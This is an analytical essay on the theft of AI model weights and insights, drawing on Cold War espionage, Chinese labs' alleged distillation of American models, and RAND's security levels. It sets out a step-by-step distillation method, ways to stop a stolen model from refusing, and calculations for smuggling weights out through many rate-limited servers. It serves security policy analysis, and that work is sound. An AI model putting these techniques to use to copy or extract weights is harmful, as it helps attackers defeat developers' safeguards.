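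The 13-fold figure probably overstates how fast a thief would lose this advantage. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers may charge extra for a new level of performance until competitors catch up. A thief pays for chips and electricity, not for the developer's profit, so a fall in that profit does not make the thief's costs less competitive. *The Price of Progress* (2025), a separate study, found a slower decline, with the cost of a given score falling between 5-fold and 10-fold a year. Roodman and Bye also acknowledge that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to the cost of useful work.

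Some dangers do not shrink as better models appear. A model that can guide someone through making a biological weapon will still be able to do so in five years. The danger of cyberattacks should shrink eventually, because defenders can use newer models to find and fix the flaws a stolen model could find. But Lohn points out that organisations are often slow to install fixes, and attackers can study a published fix to identify the flaw in systems that do not have it yet.

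### One theft and repeated thefts

A thief with continuing access to the owner's computers could take each new model when it appeared. Suppose instead that a country steals a model only once. It is normally six months behind the owner, both improve at a steady pace, and it can use the stolen model at once. The theft brings it level with the owner, but it then falls behind by a month each month. After six months, its own models are as good as the stolen one, and it is six months behind again.

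| Thefts per year, evenly spaced | Average lag over the year (months) |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| 1 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 0.5 |

A single theft reduces the average lag by a quarter, and four reduce it by three-quarters. Any delay in getting each stolen model to run would make the benefit smaller. With a two-month delay, a country that stole four models a year would be about three and a half months behind on average instead of one and a half.

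The longest-serving Cold War spies provided this kind of continuing access. John Walker, whose ring told the Soviet Union about American submarine propellers, sold it Navy secrets for about 17 years. An intruder who copies terabytes of data every few months has more chances of being caught than one who does it once. According to the table, a thief without access to the next model would lose the advantage in six months, so finding and removing an intruder is still worthwhile for the owner after a model has been stolen.

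That conclusion assumes that the stolen model does nothing to improve the thief's own research.

### A stolen model as a source of expertise

A thief during the Cold War could not steal the engineers who understood the design. A stolen model that can do AI research might replace some of that expertise. If it could help build its own successor, the thief would no longer need to steal each new model, and a lack of experienced researchers would matter less. This is the strongest reason to doubt that the limits on Soviet copying will apply to weights.

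According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), OpenAI estimated in November that its agents completed, without human help, 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. The figure was 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent.

Agents may have improved less than this suggests, because researchers also changed which tasks they delegated. If they learned to choose tasks that agents are good at, the success rate would have risen even with the same model. The comparison still helps show what a thief about half a year behind could gain. Its own agents might be closer to the March figures than the October ones, and the theft would make up the difference.

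AI agents seem especially good at troubleshooting, which used to depend on tacit knowledge. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported that agents excelled at troubleshooting the company's research infrastructure. Fewer researchers were coming to the sessions where specialists helped them with failed experiments, and one team had stopped holding them. East German chip factories had lacked this kind of help with troubleshooting their smuggled equipment.

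However, OpenAI's agents work with its code and records, and its researchers can correct them. Over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the six months before the September report involved at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up very little of the agents' work. In interviews for the November report, researchers criticised the agents' judgement and credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed. They also said OpenAI's coding agent had helped to produce important insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, so this reliance on people may not last.

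A thief would not need many chips to run the agents themselves. For each researcher, OpenAI's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays each day, or about 1.9 agents running around the clock. To match this, a thief with 1,000 researchers would need 1,900 agents, which would take about 600 chips even in the least efficient row of the earlier table. The real number is probably higher, since the median OpenAI researcher's use was worth $2,400 a day at list prices. But a large Chinese developer could afford even 6,000 chips. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about rapid AI progress, likewise assumes that the leading company uses only about 6 percent of its computing capacity to run research assistants.

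Testing the agents' ideas takes much more computing power. OpenAI used most of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and other work besides the final training runs. Its September report says that computing capacity limits progress and may become a more important limit as others disappear. The slower track sets the pace, as it did in the Soviet bomb project, so a thief with good researchers and few chips would gain less from a stolen model than one with plenty of chips and few good researchers.

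How much agents speed up the whole process is uncertain. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks studying this at Anthropic in 2026. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at 1.9 times the earlier rate. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. But the 1.9 estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models.

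Suppose an owner makes 1.9 years of progress, measured at the old rate, in each calendar year, while a rival without good research agents makes one. If the rival starts half a year behind, it will be 1.4 years behind after twelve months. Stealing the model could keep the gap from growing if the rival had similar chips and researchers. If the owner's speed-up were 1.4 instead of 1.9, the gap would grow only to 0.9 years, so the theft would prevent less. Real rivals also have research agents, which further reduces the benefit of theft.

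In this example, the theft gains the thief more than the half-year between the stolen model and its own, because the thief also uses the stolen model to improve faster. But the owner has the same model and usually more chips to run it on. A thief could fall behind more slowly or stop falling further behind, but it would need some other advantage to overtake the owner.

### When know-how becomes a file

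A thief could take expertise from a company's files as well as from its model. Lohn argues that companies are turning tacit knowledge into files as they reorganise their work around AI. Agents are most useful when they have plenty of information, so people have started to record conversations, decisions and procedures that used to exist only in employees' memories.

Lohn's example is the extreme ultraviolet lithography machine, which prints the patterns on the most advanced chips. Building one is difficult even with stolen designs, and keeping it running takes decades of experience that teams of engineers have in their heads. If those engineers write down what they do so that an AI agent can help them, a spy can copy part of that experience.

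A thief who took both the weights and such files could gain more than from either alone. The files would give the stolen model the background that OpenAI's agents get from working inside OpenAI, and the model could search them much faster than the thief's engineers could. If the owner trained the model on its own research code, the weights may already contain some of this knowledge.

Lohn does not measure how much tacit knowledge companies have converted this way, and some of it will probably never be recorded in files. AI research is more exposed than chip manufacturing because most of the work already happens on computers, which store the code, experimental results and discussions of what went wrong.

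Developers think such information would help their competitors. When Anthropic published its study, it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic has commercial reasons to be cautious, so the removal doesn't show how useful the evidence would have been.

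### China's reasons to steal

A country that can use stolen weights may still have little reason to steal them. Lohn thinks China's incentives are mixed and were limited until recently. In his view, American companies are racing to build the most capable systems at almost any cost, while China wants its models used as widely as possible. Chinese developers offer free models that are good enough for many purposes, and even large American companies use them. A developer with this strategy has less need for the best model.

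The Chinese government has also been wary of American technology. It blocks American AI services, and the US commerce secretary told the Senate in April 2026 that China had not bought any of the advanced chips that the United States had recently agreed to sell. Lohn suggests that Chinese leaders fear relying on technology that a rival could cut off or tamper with. A thief with its own copy of the weights would not have to worry about the owner withdrawing them, but could still fear that someone had altered them.

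Lohn thinks the reasons to steal models grow stronger as the models become more useful in cyberattacks. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, so stealing it was the only way for China to find out what the model could do. AI companies also held lists of thousands of unfixed software flaws, which would be valuable to an attacker even without the weights. Theft could also help Chinese industry and take business from American companies.

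Chip smuggling, recruitment of researchers and distillation all suggest that China is willing to get around American restrictions. They are weaker evidence that it would prioritize stealing weights, because none of them requires the difficult work of breaking into a well-guarded network. Lohn was also speaking before the release of K3, which came close to the best public American models. A country with a model that good gains little from stealing one its rivals already sell, and would do better to target models they have not released.

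## Other routes to the same capability

A country that can build, buy or copy something close to a frontier model has less reason to steal one. Reaching the same capability by another route is called substitution. Protecting one item does little for its owner if a rival can take another route that costs about as much and takes about as long. Suppose a rival could copy a machine from stolen drawings in three years, or buy a sample and copy that in three and a half. Locking up the drawings would then delay the rival by only six months, however valuable the drawings are.

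### Buying, visiting and stealing in the 1970s

During détente, the Soviet Union used several routes at once to get Western technology, many of them legal. In 1973 it offered to buy 50 transport aircraft from Lockheed, which was short of money, if the company would build and equip a modern "aircraft city" on Soviet territory. It made a similar offer to Boeing. Weiss thinks the Soviets were playing the two companies off against each other to get technical data from the bidding. A company has to describe its product to win an order, so a buyer can learn about the technology even if it never places one.

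The Soviets also used trade delegations. A group of leading Soviet computer and electronics specialists got visas to visit the Uranus Liquid Crystal Watch Company, a small firm on Long Island. Three days before they arrived, they asked to add nearly every American computer and semiconductor company to their tour, which left the Defense Department no time to object. This too was legal, and Weiss believes Line X had studied the American rules to find the gap.

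Some purchases relied on espionage. In 1972 Soviet buyers quietly bought a quarter of the American grain harvest while Soviet intelligence listened to the dealers' phone calls. Line X also used front companies, including one it set up solely to buy an embargoed computer. The US Commerce Department discovered that scheme, intercepted the shipping container and filled it with sandbags.

Published material was cheaper than any of these and made up most of the documents the Soviet programme acquired. But the routes provided different kinds of knowledge. Visitors to a factory could see how workers organised production, which a manual might leave out, and engineers could take measurements from a purchased sample. Closing a route therefore hurt the Soviet Union most when no other route supplied the same kind of knowledge.

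### The 1974 limits on computer exports

In late 1973 President Nixon asked a White House council which computers the United States could safely sell to Communist countries, and Weiss ran the study. His team expected the Soviet Union to spend its scarce foreign currency on the most powerful machines, which were also the riskiest to sell because governments used them for nuclear weapons calculations and cryptography. The study recommended allowing sales of somewhat more powerful computers than before, but banning sales of the largest ones and restricting the technology for making them. Nixon approved the recommendations on 14 March 1974.

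Weiss writes that Soviet engineers now had to design comparable computers themselves, and that Line X had to steal what they could not work out. The shift towards theft was probably smaller than this suggests, because the KGB had set up Directorate T four years earlier and the Soviet bloc was already copying IBM's System/360. The Soviet request for IBM 370 documents no older than 1974 fits Weiss's account, but the Ministry of the Radio Industry might have wanted them even if it could have bought the machines.

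The ban seems to have worked for the most powerful computers. Weiss writes that Line X never obtained the design of a supercomputer and that Soviet scientists could not build one on their own. Theft was a poor substitute for buying because the Soviets could have used a purchased machine as it was, while a stolen design would still have required factories that could make the parts.

### How distillation works

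The main substitute for stealing weights today is distillation. In CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, points out that American developers have invested heavily in protecting their weights, but distillers do not need the weights. They need only the model's answers, which they obtain as follows:

1. The distiller collects prompts that call for the skill it wants, such as programming tasks. This is often the hardest part, according to Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*.
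2. It sends the prompts to the stronger model, known as the teacher, and saves the answers. It also tries to get the teacher's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that many American developers hide from customers.
3. It removes duplicates, errors and poor answers, sometimes by asking the teacher to check them.
4. It trains its own model, the student, to predict the teacher's text one token at a time. Developers call this supervised fine-tuning when the examples are high-quality solutions.
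5. It continues with reinforcement learning, in which the student tries to solve problems and the training strengthens whatever worked. The teacher can help here by grading the attempts.

The student model learns to handle problems like those in the prompts much as the teacher does. It does not receive the teacher's architecture or training data, and it may do badly on problems the prompts did not cover.

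Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, explains in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that distillation originally had a stricter meaning, in which a student model learns the probability that a teacher model gives to every possible next token. The teacher might give one word a probability of 60 percent and another 30 percent, but a customer usually sees only the word it picks. Someone who had stolen the weights could see all the probabilities and query the model without an account that the owner might close.

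The student's size also limits what it can learn. DeepSeek distilled its R1 model into several smaller ones. On a difficult mathematics exam, R1 scored 79.8 percent, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent.

Reinforcement learning is harder to replace with distillation. The student model has to learn from its own attempts, and generating them takes most of the computing power in this stage. A distiller therefore still needs chips, suitable problems and skilled engineers. Lambert thinks distillation has become less important as developers have done more reinforcement learning. He adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, since researchers building open models have had trouble using the most capable ones to teach theirs.

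Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) tentatively estimates that distillation could let a company get close to the frontier with several times less computing power. That would narrow the gap between American and Chinese companies without closing it, because Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. If distillation cut the computing power a company needed to a third, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to the equivalent of about 3.3-fold. The estimate relies on a few models and benchmarks, and the savings were much larger in mathematics than in science questions, so it may not apply to other skills.

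### What Anthropic and the American agencies reported

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which had generated over 16 million exchanges. MiniMax generated more than 13 million of these, Moonshot AI 3.4 million and DeepSeek about 150,000. All three wanted Claude's reasoning, coding or ability to use software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude answer politically sensitive questions in ways that would satisfy Chinese censors.

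Lambert estimates that the exchanges contained 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each. By comparison, his institute used 20 billion tokens of such examples to fine-tune its Olmo 3 model. On the same assumption, DeepSeek's exchanges contained only about 1.5 billion to 4 billion tokens, which Lambert considers too few to have much effect on its next model. He may be underestimating the effect, since Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens were enough to distil R1.

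Anthropic caught MiniMax distilling its models before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to that model within 24 hours. A distiller can evidently keep up with an owner's releases as long as the owner keeps selling access, whereas a thief who has copied one model's weights has to break in again to get the next model.

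Anthropic says it traced some accounts to specific DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Outsiders cannot check this evidence. Anthropic also competes with these companies and supports export controls on chips. But OpenAI and Google reported similar activity, so Anthropic probably did not mistake ordinary customers for distillers.

The companies' behaviour is weaker evidence of how much they gained. CNAS argues that distillation must be benefiting them, because otherwise several capable companies would be making a remarkable mistake. Their behaviour shows that they expected the benefit to exceed the cost, but distillation cost little compared with training a model, so a modest benefit would have been enough. CNAS acknowledges that measuring the benefit directly would require training the same model twice, with and without the distilled data.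 Outsiders lack the data and the hundreds of millions of dollars this would take.

In September 2026 the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI went further, naming DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai and describing distillation as the core of these companies' development strategy. The agencies also thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation campaigns.

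Some of the details in their advisory do not fit the release dates. The agencies list twelve American models that they say DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, and at least nine of the twelve came out after that. Three of them, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in August and September 2025, after the period the agencies give. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of V3 and R1 that DeepSeek released during 2025, but they describe R1 as a model from early 2025.

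The agencies make a similar mistake about MiniMax. They name Gemini 3 Pro as a source for its M2 model, but MiniMax released M2 in October 2025, before Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model.

The lists are therefore better evidence of which models the companies queried than of which ones helped train a particular product. The errors do not disprove the distillation, which the developers had reported separately, but they make it harder to accept the agencies' claim that distillation was the core of the companies' work. That claim depends on knowing what the data contributed to each model.

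### The replies and the evidence of original work

None of the three companies that Anthropic accused in February had responded when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. In September, four of the six companies in the advisory did not immediately reply to the Associated Press (2026). According to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), however, China's commerce ministry called distillation a normal practice that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the United States punished Chinese companies for it.

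American companies also learn from Chinese models. Fortune reports that the American company Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. But Moonshot had published the weights of K2.5, while Anthropic does not offer Claude in China and forbids customers to train competing models on Claude's outputs. The dispute is therefore about permission, since the technique is the same in both cases.

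Moonshot AI denied that Kimi K3 was a distilled copy. Huang Zhenxin, who runs its business with corporate customers, credited original changes to the architecture, as the company had at the launch. Moonshot said these changes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as K2. Huang also described a new training method that he said got as much out of 20 trillion tokens of data as older methods got out of 40 trillion. These are Moonshot's claims about its own product, but it published the weights and a technical report, so other developers can examine the architecture, though not the training data, where any distilled material would be.

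Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made the most specific accusation in July, when he said Moonshot had trained K3 on Claude Fable 5. The security agencies repeated it in September. Wallstreetcn's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* reports that Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a world record.

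Xia's argument rules out using Fable for most of K3's training, but not for a final round of fine-tuning, which can be done in days. MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model shows that a company that already has accounts could start collecting data at once. Lambert nonetheless thinks Fable probably had no effect on K3. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that other researchers saw no evidence for the accusation. Even Dean Ball of OpenAI, who criticised the release of K3, accepted that distillation could not explain its performance.

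Older Claude and GPT models could still have contributed to K3 or other Chinese models. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) describes a test by Chinese academics in which Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude and DeepSeek-V3 said that OpenAI had created it. This suggests training on the outputs of American models, though the models might also have picked up such phrases from chatbot conversations posted on the web. Cheung reviewed dozens of Chinese papers on distillation, including several by military researchers, and concluded that distillation is important to Chinese AI but "not decisive".

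Other analysts think distillation plays an even smaller role. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, accepts that outputs from frontier models give a student model a good start in reasoning, but doubts that Chinese companies would slow down much without them. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback without distillation, mainly for independent companies such as Moonshot, because larger ones like ByteDance have plenty of their own data. The evidence supports a middle position. Distillation probably saved Chinese companies time and computing power, especially when they entered a new area, but original research and their own training runs seem to account for more of their progress.

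### Hiring people and finding chips

A company can also learn by hiring its rivals' employees, who bring tacit knowledge that neither a weights file nor a model's answers contain. The Soviet Union benefited in this way from Joel Barr and Alfred Sarant, two American engineers who had belonged to the Rosenberg spy ring and later defected. Weiss probably overstates their role in crediting them with setting up the modern Soviet microelectronics industry, since it depended on thousands of Soviet engineers and remained far behind the American one.

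AI researchers often change employers, but Epoch AI doubts that this favours the companies that are behind. Researchers move in both directions, and the companies with the most computing power can pay the most. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

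Rivals can reproduce some ideas without hiring anyone. After OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, several other companies built their own within months. But a company that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime.

Some employees take secrets with them illegally. In 2024 the US Justice Department charged a former Google engineer with stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). Such an employee could provide algorithmic insights without having access to the weights.

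Each of these routes requires chips, whether to train a student model, test ideas that a new employee brings, or run stolen weights. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) cites a Federal Reserve estimate that the United States had about 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity in 2025, compared with China's 14 percent.

Chinese companies have got around the American limits on chip sales in several ways. An American official said in February that DeepSeek had probably trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. Other companies rented chips from cloud providers in third countries, or physically carried their training data to data centres in Southeast Asia. Distillation also helps them get around the limits, because the teacher model's owner supplies the computing power that generates the answers. Lambert thinks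 getting access to a forbidden model is much easier than smuggling and setting up tens of thousands of chips.

As in 1974, limits on one route seem to have increased the use of others. When CNAS published its report in June 2026, American export rules covered the sale of chips but not of computing time, so a Chinese company could use chips abroad that it could not import.

Effective limits on the use of chips abroad would slow Chinese companies whichever route they take. The limits would also make stolen weights less useful, since the companies would have fewer chips to run the model on. But a company with too few chips to train a frontier model may still have enough to run one, so tighter limits could make theft more attractive.

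### How much weight security can prevent

Just Security reports that Chinese models have been about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023. That lag already reflects whatever Chinese companies gained from distillation. Suppose a thief could get a stolen model running in one month, and that Chinese companies would be ten months behind without distillation. Both figures are guesses.

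| What the owner prevents | Months until a rival has an equivalent model |
|---|---|
| Neither theft nor distillation | 1 |
| Distillation only | 1 |
| Theft only | 7 |
| Both | 10 |

In this example, securing the weights delays the rival by six months if it can still distil, and by nine if it cannot. Stopping distillation adds three months, but only if the weights are also secure. If Lambert is right that distillation now helps little, the nine-month delay should be closer to seven, and nearly all of it would come from securing the weights.

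The table applies to each model separately. A rival that cannot steal a model's weights still reaches the same capability seven months later, and it keeps improving at its own pace. Weight security can therefore prevent a sudden jump in a rival's capability, but it does little to slow its progress through its own research, published work and distillation.

Anthropic, CNAS and the American agencies have not accused any Chinese company of building its models from stolen weights. If their accounts are complete, better weight security would have prevented almost none of the Chinese progress so far. There may be no known thefts of this kind because existing security worked, because Chinese companies found it cheaper to distil, or because a theft went undetected.

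Weights are most worth stealing when the other routes are closed. A rival can't distil a model that its developer keeps entirely to itself, so it would have to steal the weights or build its own model. Epoch AI notes that companies with plenty of computing power could reserve their best models for themselves or for selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

The owner of a model on public sale may also restrict what customers can get from it. If the model refuses to help with a cyberattack, a distiller cannot easily collect examples of how it would carry one out. Someone with the weights could read the model's full reasoning, retrain the model to stop refusing, and use it without the owner seeing the prompts. An intelligence service might therefore want the weights even if a company in the same country was satisfied with distillation.

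A developer that makes distillation harder, by restricting access or altering its answers to suspected distillers, gives its rivals more reason to steal the weights.

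## Guarding a secret and what it costs

The owner of a secret can protect it in four ways: giving fewer people access, dividing the knowledge so that nobody has all of it (compartmentalisation), investigating the people trusted with it (vetting), and using technical barriers such as fences and encryption.

Limiting access helps because every extra person is another chance of a leak. If each of n people has a probability p of passing on the secret, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of them does is

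1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each person independently has a one in a thousand chance of leaking the secret, the chance that at least one of them does is about 3 percent for 30 people, 10 percent for 100 and 63 percent for 1,000. Vetting lowers each person's chance of leaking. Compartmentalisation reduces how much each leak gives away, and a technical barrier can stop even people with access from taking the secret out of the building.

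### Security in the Manhattan Project

The American atomic bomb programme used all four methods. It employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), an article on protecting AI that could match people at all intellectual work. Most workers knew only their own task. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, workers who ran the uranium separation machines turned dials for months without knowing what they were making. Scientists at Los Alamos lived with their families in a guarded town, where censors read their letters.

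In a 2021 book on nuclear secrecy, Wellerstein concludes that this system kept the project secret from Germany and Japan, and from most American politicians and the public. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating military spending, stopped asking about one of the plants when the secretary of war requested it. But the system did not keep the project secret from the Soviet Union, which was then an ally.

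Known Soviet spies made up less than 0.1 percent of the Manhattan Project's employees, but several of them worked where the most valuable knowledge was. Compartments were weak at Los Alamos because J. Robert Oppenheimer, its scientific director, thought that designing a bomb required open discussion, and scientists could attend a weekly meeting about the whole problem. One spy, Klaus Fuchs, had worked on uranium separation in New York before moving to Los Alamos, so he carried knowledge from one compartment to another. Compartments worked better elsewhere. Another spy, Russell McNutt, could supply plans of the Oak Ridge plant but not the design of the bomb, so Moscow needed other spies for the design.

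Vetting failed partly because the Manhattan Project needed the people it was checking. Fuchs had been a communist activist in Germany, but the British had cleared him and the Americans accepted their judgement. Theodore Hall, also a communist, was 18 when Los Alamos recruited him from Harvard. Security officers objected to Oppenheimer because of his communist friends and relatives, but General Groves, who ran the project, overruled them because he considered Oppenheimer essential.

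The FBI and Army intelligence also split counterintelligence between them, and they were hostile to each other. This made it harder to connect what the FBI knew about Soviet officers and American communists with what the Army knew about the project's staff. American codebreakers identified Fuchs from Soviet cables only in 1949. They identified Hall too, but the government never prosecuted him, because it would have had to reveal in court that it could read the cables.

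Wellerstein suggests that the project's leaders put more effort into avoiding oversight at home than into catching Soviet spies. Groves worried that Congress would cut off the money if it learned how much the project cost, or investigate him after the war. He later told a congressional hearing that his security staff had mainly tried to prevent leaks and indiscretions, not to find disloyal people. This testimony fits Wellerstein's claim, but it was also a convenient excuse for missing the spies. In 1954 he testified that he had regarded Russia as the enemy almost from the start and had run the project on that basis. Domestic secrecy seems to have been a major aim, but there is less evidence that it mattered more to the project's leaders than catching spies.

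Secrecy also slowed the work. The physicist Richard Feynman, who supervised a group of calculating-machine operators at Los Alamos, recalled that they solved three problems in nine months when they didn't know what the numbers were for. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them, they solved nine in three months. Practice probably explains some of the improvement. Feynman also found that workers at Oak Ridge were storing uranium in quantities that risked a chain reaction, because nobody had explained the danger to them.

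The wartime programme protected its uranium much better than its ideas. Alan Nunn May gave the Soviets 162 micrograms of uranium-235, whereas a bomb needs many kilograms. Model weights are more like the uranium than the ideas, but a thief can copy them and leave the original in place, so the owner cannot discover the theft by checking whether anything is missing.

### What export controls cost American companies

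Refusing to sell a technology also costs money. In 1987 the National Academies panel estimated that export controls had cost the American economy $9.3 billion in 1985, about 0.2 percent of its output, and had reduced employment by 188,000 jobs. The estimated cost rose to $17.1 billion when the panel included the wider effects of the lost sales and research.

Well over half of the $9.3 billion came from lost sales to customers in other Western countries, which were not the target of the controls. American companies often needed a licence for these sales as well, in case the buyer passed the goods on. Some customers avoided the licensing delay by buying from another country. The estimate relied partly on a survey of exporters, who stood to gain from looser rules, and it did not subtract whatever the controls saved in defence spending. It is a rough measure of the cost and does not show whether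 the controls were worth it.

An AI company would face a similar cost if it withheld its best model or sold it only to customers it had vetted. Some of the customers it did not serve would probably turn to open-weight models, including Chinese ones, and the company would have less revenue to spend on research.

### RAND's levels for protecting weights

RAND bases each of its security levels for weights on the attacker that level should stop. It sorts attackers into five categories of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money available for a single operation.

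| Attacker | People and time | Budget | Level that should stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur | One person with some expertise, several days | $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunist | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3: criminal group or insider | Ten professionals, several months; or an employee with access | $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4: standard operation by a leading state | 100 specialists, a year | $10 million | SL4 |
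| OC5: top-priority operation by a leading state | 1,000 specialists, several years | $1 billion | SL5 |

The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. They can also do more than their budgets suggest, because they have often already paid for the tools. A state that has found a flaw in widely used software can use it against an AI company at little extra cost.

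RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, including unpatched software, bribery and armed break-ins. Strong protection against one does not make up for weak protection against another, because a thief needs only one way that works.

Few people need to read the full weights, so the developer can let customers and researchers use the model through software that does not give them access to the weights. It can then keep the weights on a few systems and watch those closely. The main difficulty is that a popular model has to run on many servers, each of which needs a copy of the weights.

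At SL3, a developer stores the weights centrally and lets staff use them only through restricted software. Sensitive actions require approval from more than one person. The developer also watches for disloyal employees, hires outside experts to attempt a theft, and has two independent layers of security in case one fails.

At SL4, RAND no longer trusts software alone at the most critical points. SL4 calls for the developer to isolate the stored weights and use hardware to limit how fast data can leave. The developer also uses confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected part of the chip, so that even the data centre's administrator cannot read it. Guards keep phones and other devices away from the equipment, and the developer sometimes tests the integrity of its staff.

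SL5 requires eight security layers and a completely isolated network for all weights except those being used to serve customers. Someone supervises every person who enters, and the developer accepts service interruptions rather than connect an outside device to fix a fault. In 2024 RAND judged that reaching this level was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Extra layers help only if they are independent, because an administrator who controlled all eight could defeat them together.

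The value of limiting how fast data can leave depends on how many servers the developer runs. The trillion-parameter model discussed earlier occupies 1,000 gigabytes. If it runs on a server with eight chips that each produce 1,900 tokens a second, and each token takes up four bytes, the server's answers amount to only about 61 kilobytes a second. The developer could limit outgoing data to that rate without affecting its customers.

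| What the thief can use | Time to copy the weights |
|---|---|
| An unrestricted 10-gigabit connection | 13 minutes |
| The full output of one limited server | 190 days |
| 1 percent of the output of one limited server | 52 years |
| 1 percent of the output of 1,000 limited servers | 19 days |

The limit is very effective when a thief can use only one server, but much less so when the thief can hide data in the answers of a thousand servers. This may help explain why RAND's experts disagreed so strongly about it. Some considered it extremely useful and cheap, while others thought it would not work and would interfere with normal use.

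The experts also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless the developer cut the number to a few dozen or fewer, while others considered this unnecessary or impractical. The calculation at the start of this section supports cutting the number, but the number matters less if people with access can use the weights only through software that prevents copying. The experts hardly agreed at all about the highest levels. A few believed the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed nothing would seriously hinder an OC5 operation.

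### Why insights are harder to guard

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), another RAND study, extends the framework to the techniques behind a model. Drawing on a workshop and follow-up interviews with 20 experts, it defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, matched to the same five categories of attacker, and lists 44 ways to steal an insight.

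Most of these methods also work against weights, but six are new. They include questioning an employee in casual conversation, recruiting a former employee, and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. Reading a screen is impractical for copying a terabyte of weights, but it could be enough to steal an idea. Workshop participants said that someone who overheard a phone call could learn an insight as important as the attention mechanism, the basis of most current language models.

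Insights are also in too many places to secure them all. The experts thought that even amateurs could exploit some weaknesses, such as passwords that staff had left exposed. A coding assistant that can search all of a company's files might also show an employee information from a project they aren't supposed to know about.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore make compartmentalisation the main principle. At ISL2, teams informally limit sensitive research to colleagues who need it. At ISL3, the company defines formal compartments, lists who may enter each one, and monitors what passes between them. ISL4 adds encryption between compartments, so a spy in one cannot read the files of another. At ISL5, nobody may work in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. That rule would have kept Fuchs from working on both uranium separation and the bomb.

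The burden on researchers rises quickly with the security level. ISL4 includes strict rules on foreign travel and a duty to report personal relationships. At ISL5, researchers could not work remotely on the protected insights, and some might have to live on site. Strict compartments also prevent researchers from combining ideas from different areas, which is often how they make progress. Most of the experts with intelligence backgrounds considered shielded rooms and similar physical measures essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that these measures were worth the money.

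A company does not have to protect everything equally. It could aim for the fourth level for its weights and the second for its insights if it thought the weights were the more likely target. But the weights reveal some of the insights used to make them, so a company that wants to protect its insights must also protect its weights.

### What the companies have promised

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) committed to strengthening its security as its models became more dangerous. Models at its third safety level, ASL-3, had to be "highly protected" against non-state attackers. In 2024, Anthropic planned controls that included research tools that did not expose the weights directly and temporary access to weights with a colleague's approval. In 2025, it announced limits on how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights.

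In May 2025, eight days before it first applied ASL-3 to a model, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and insiders working for a state from the threats the standard covers. ASL-3 would therefore not cover someone like Fuchs. RAND's SL3 does cover insiders, so the two standards are not equivalent despite their similar names.

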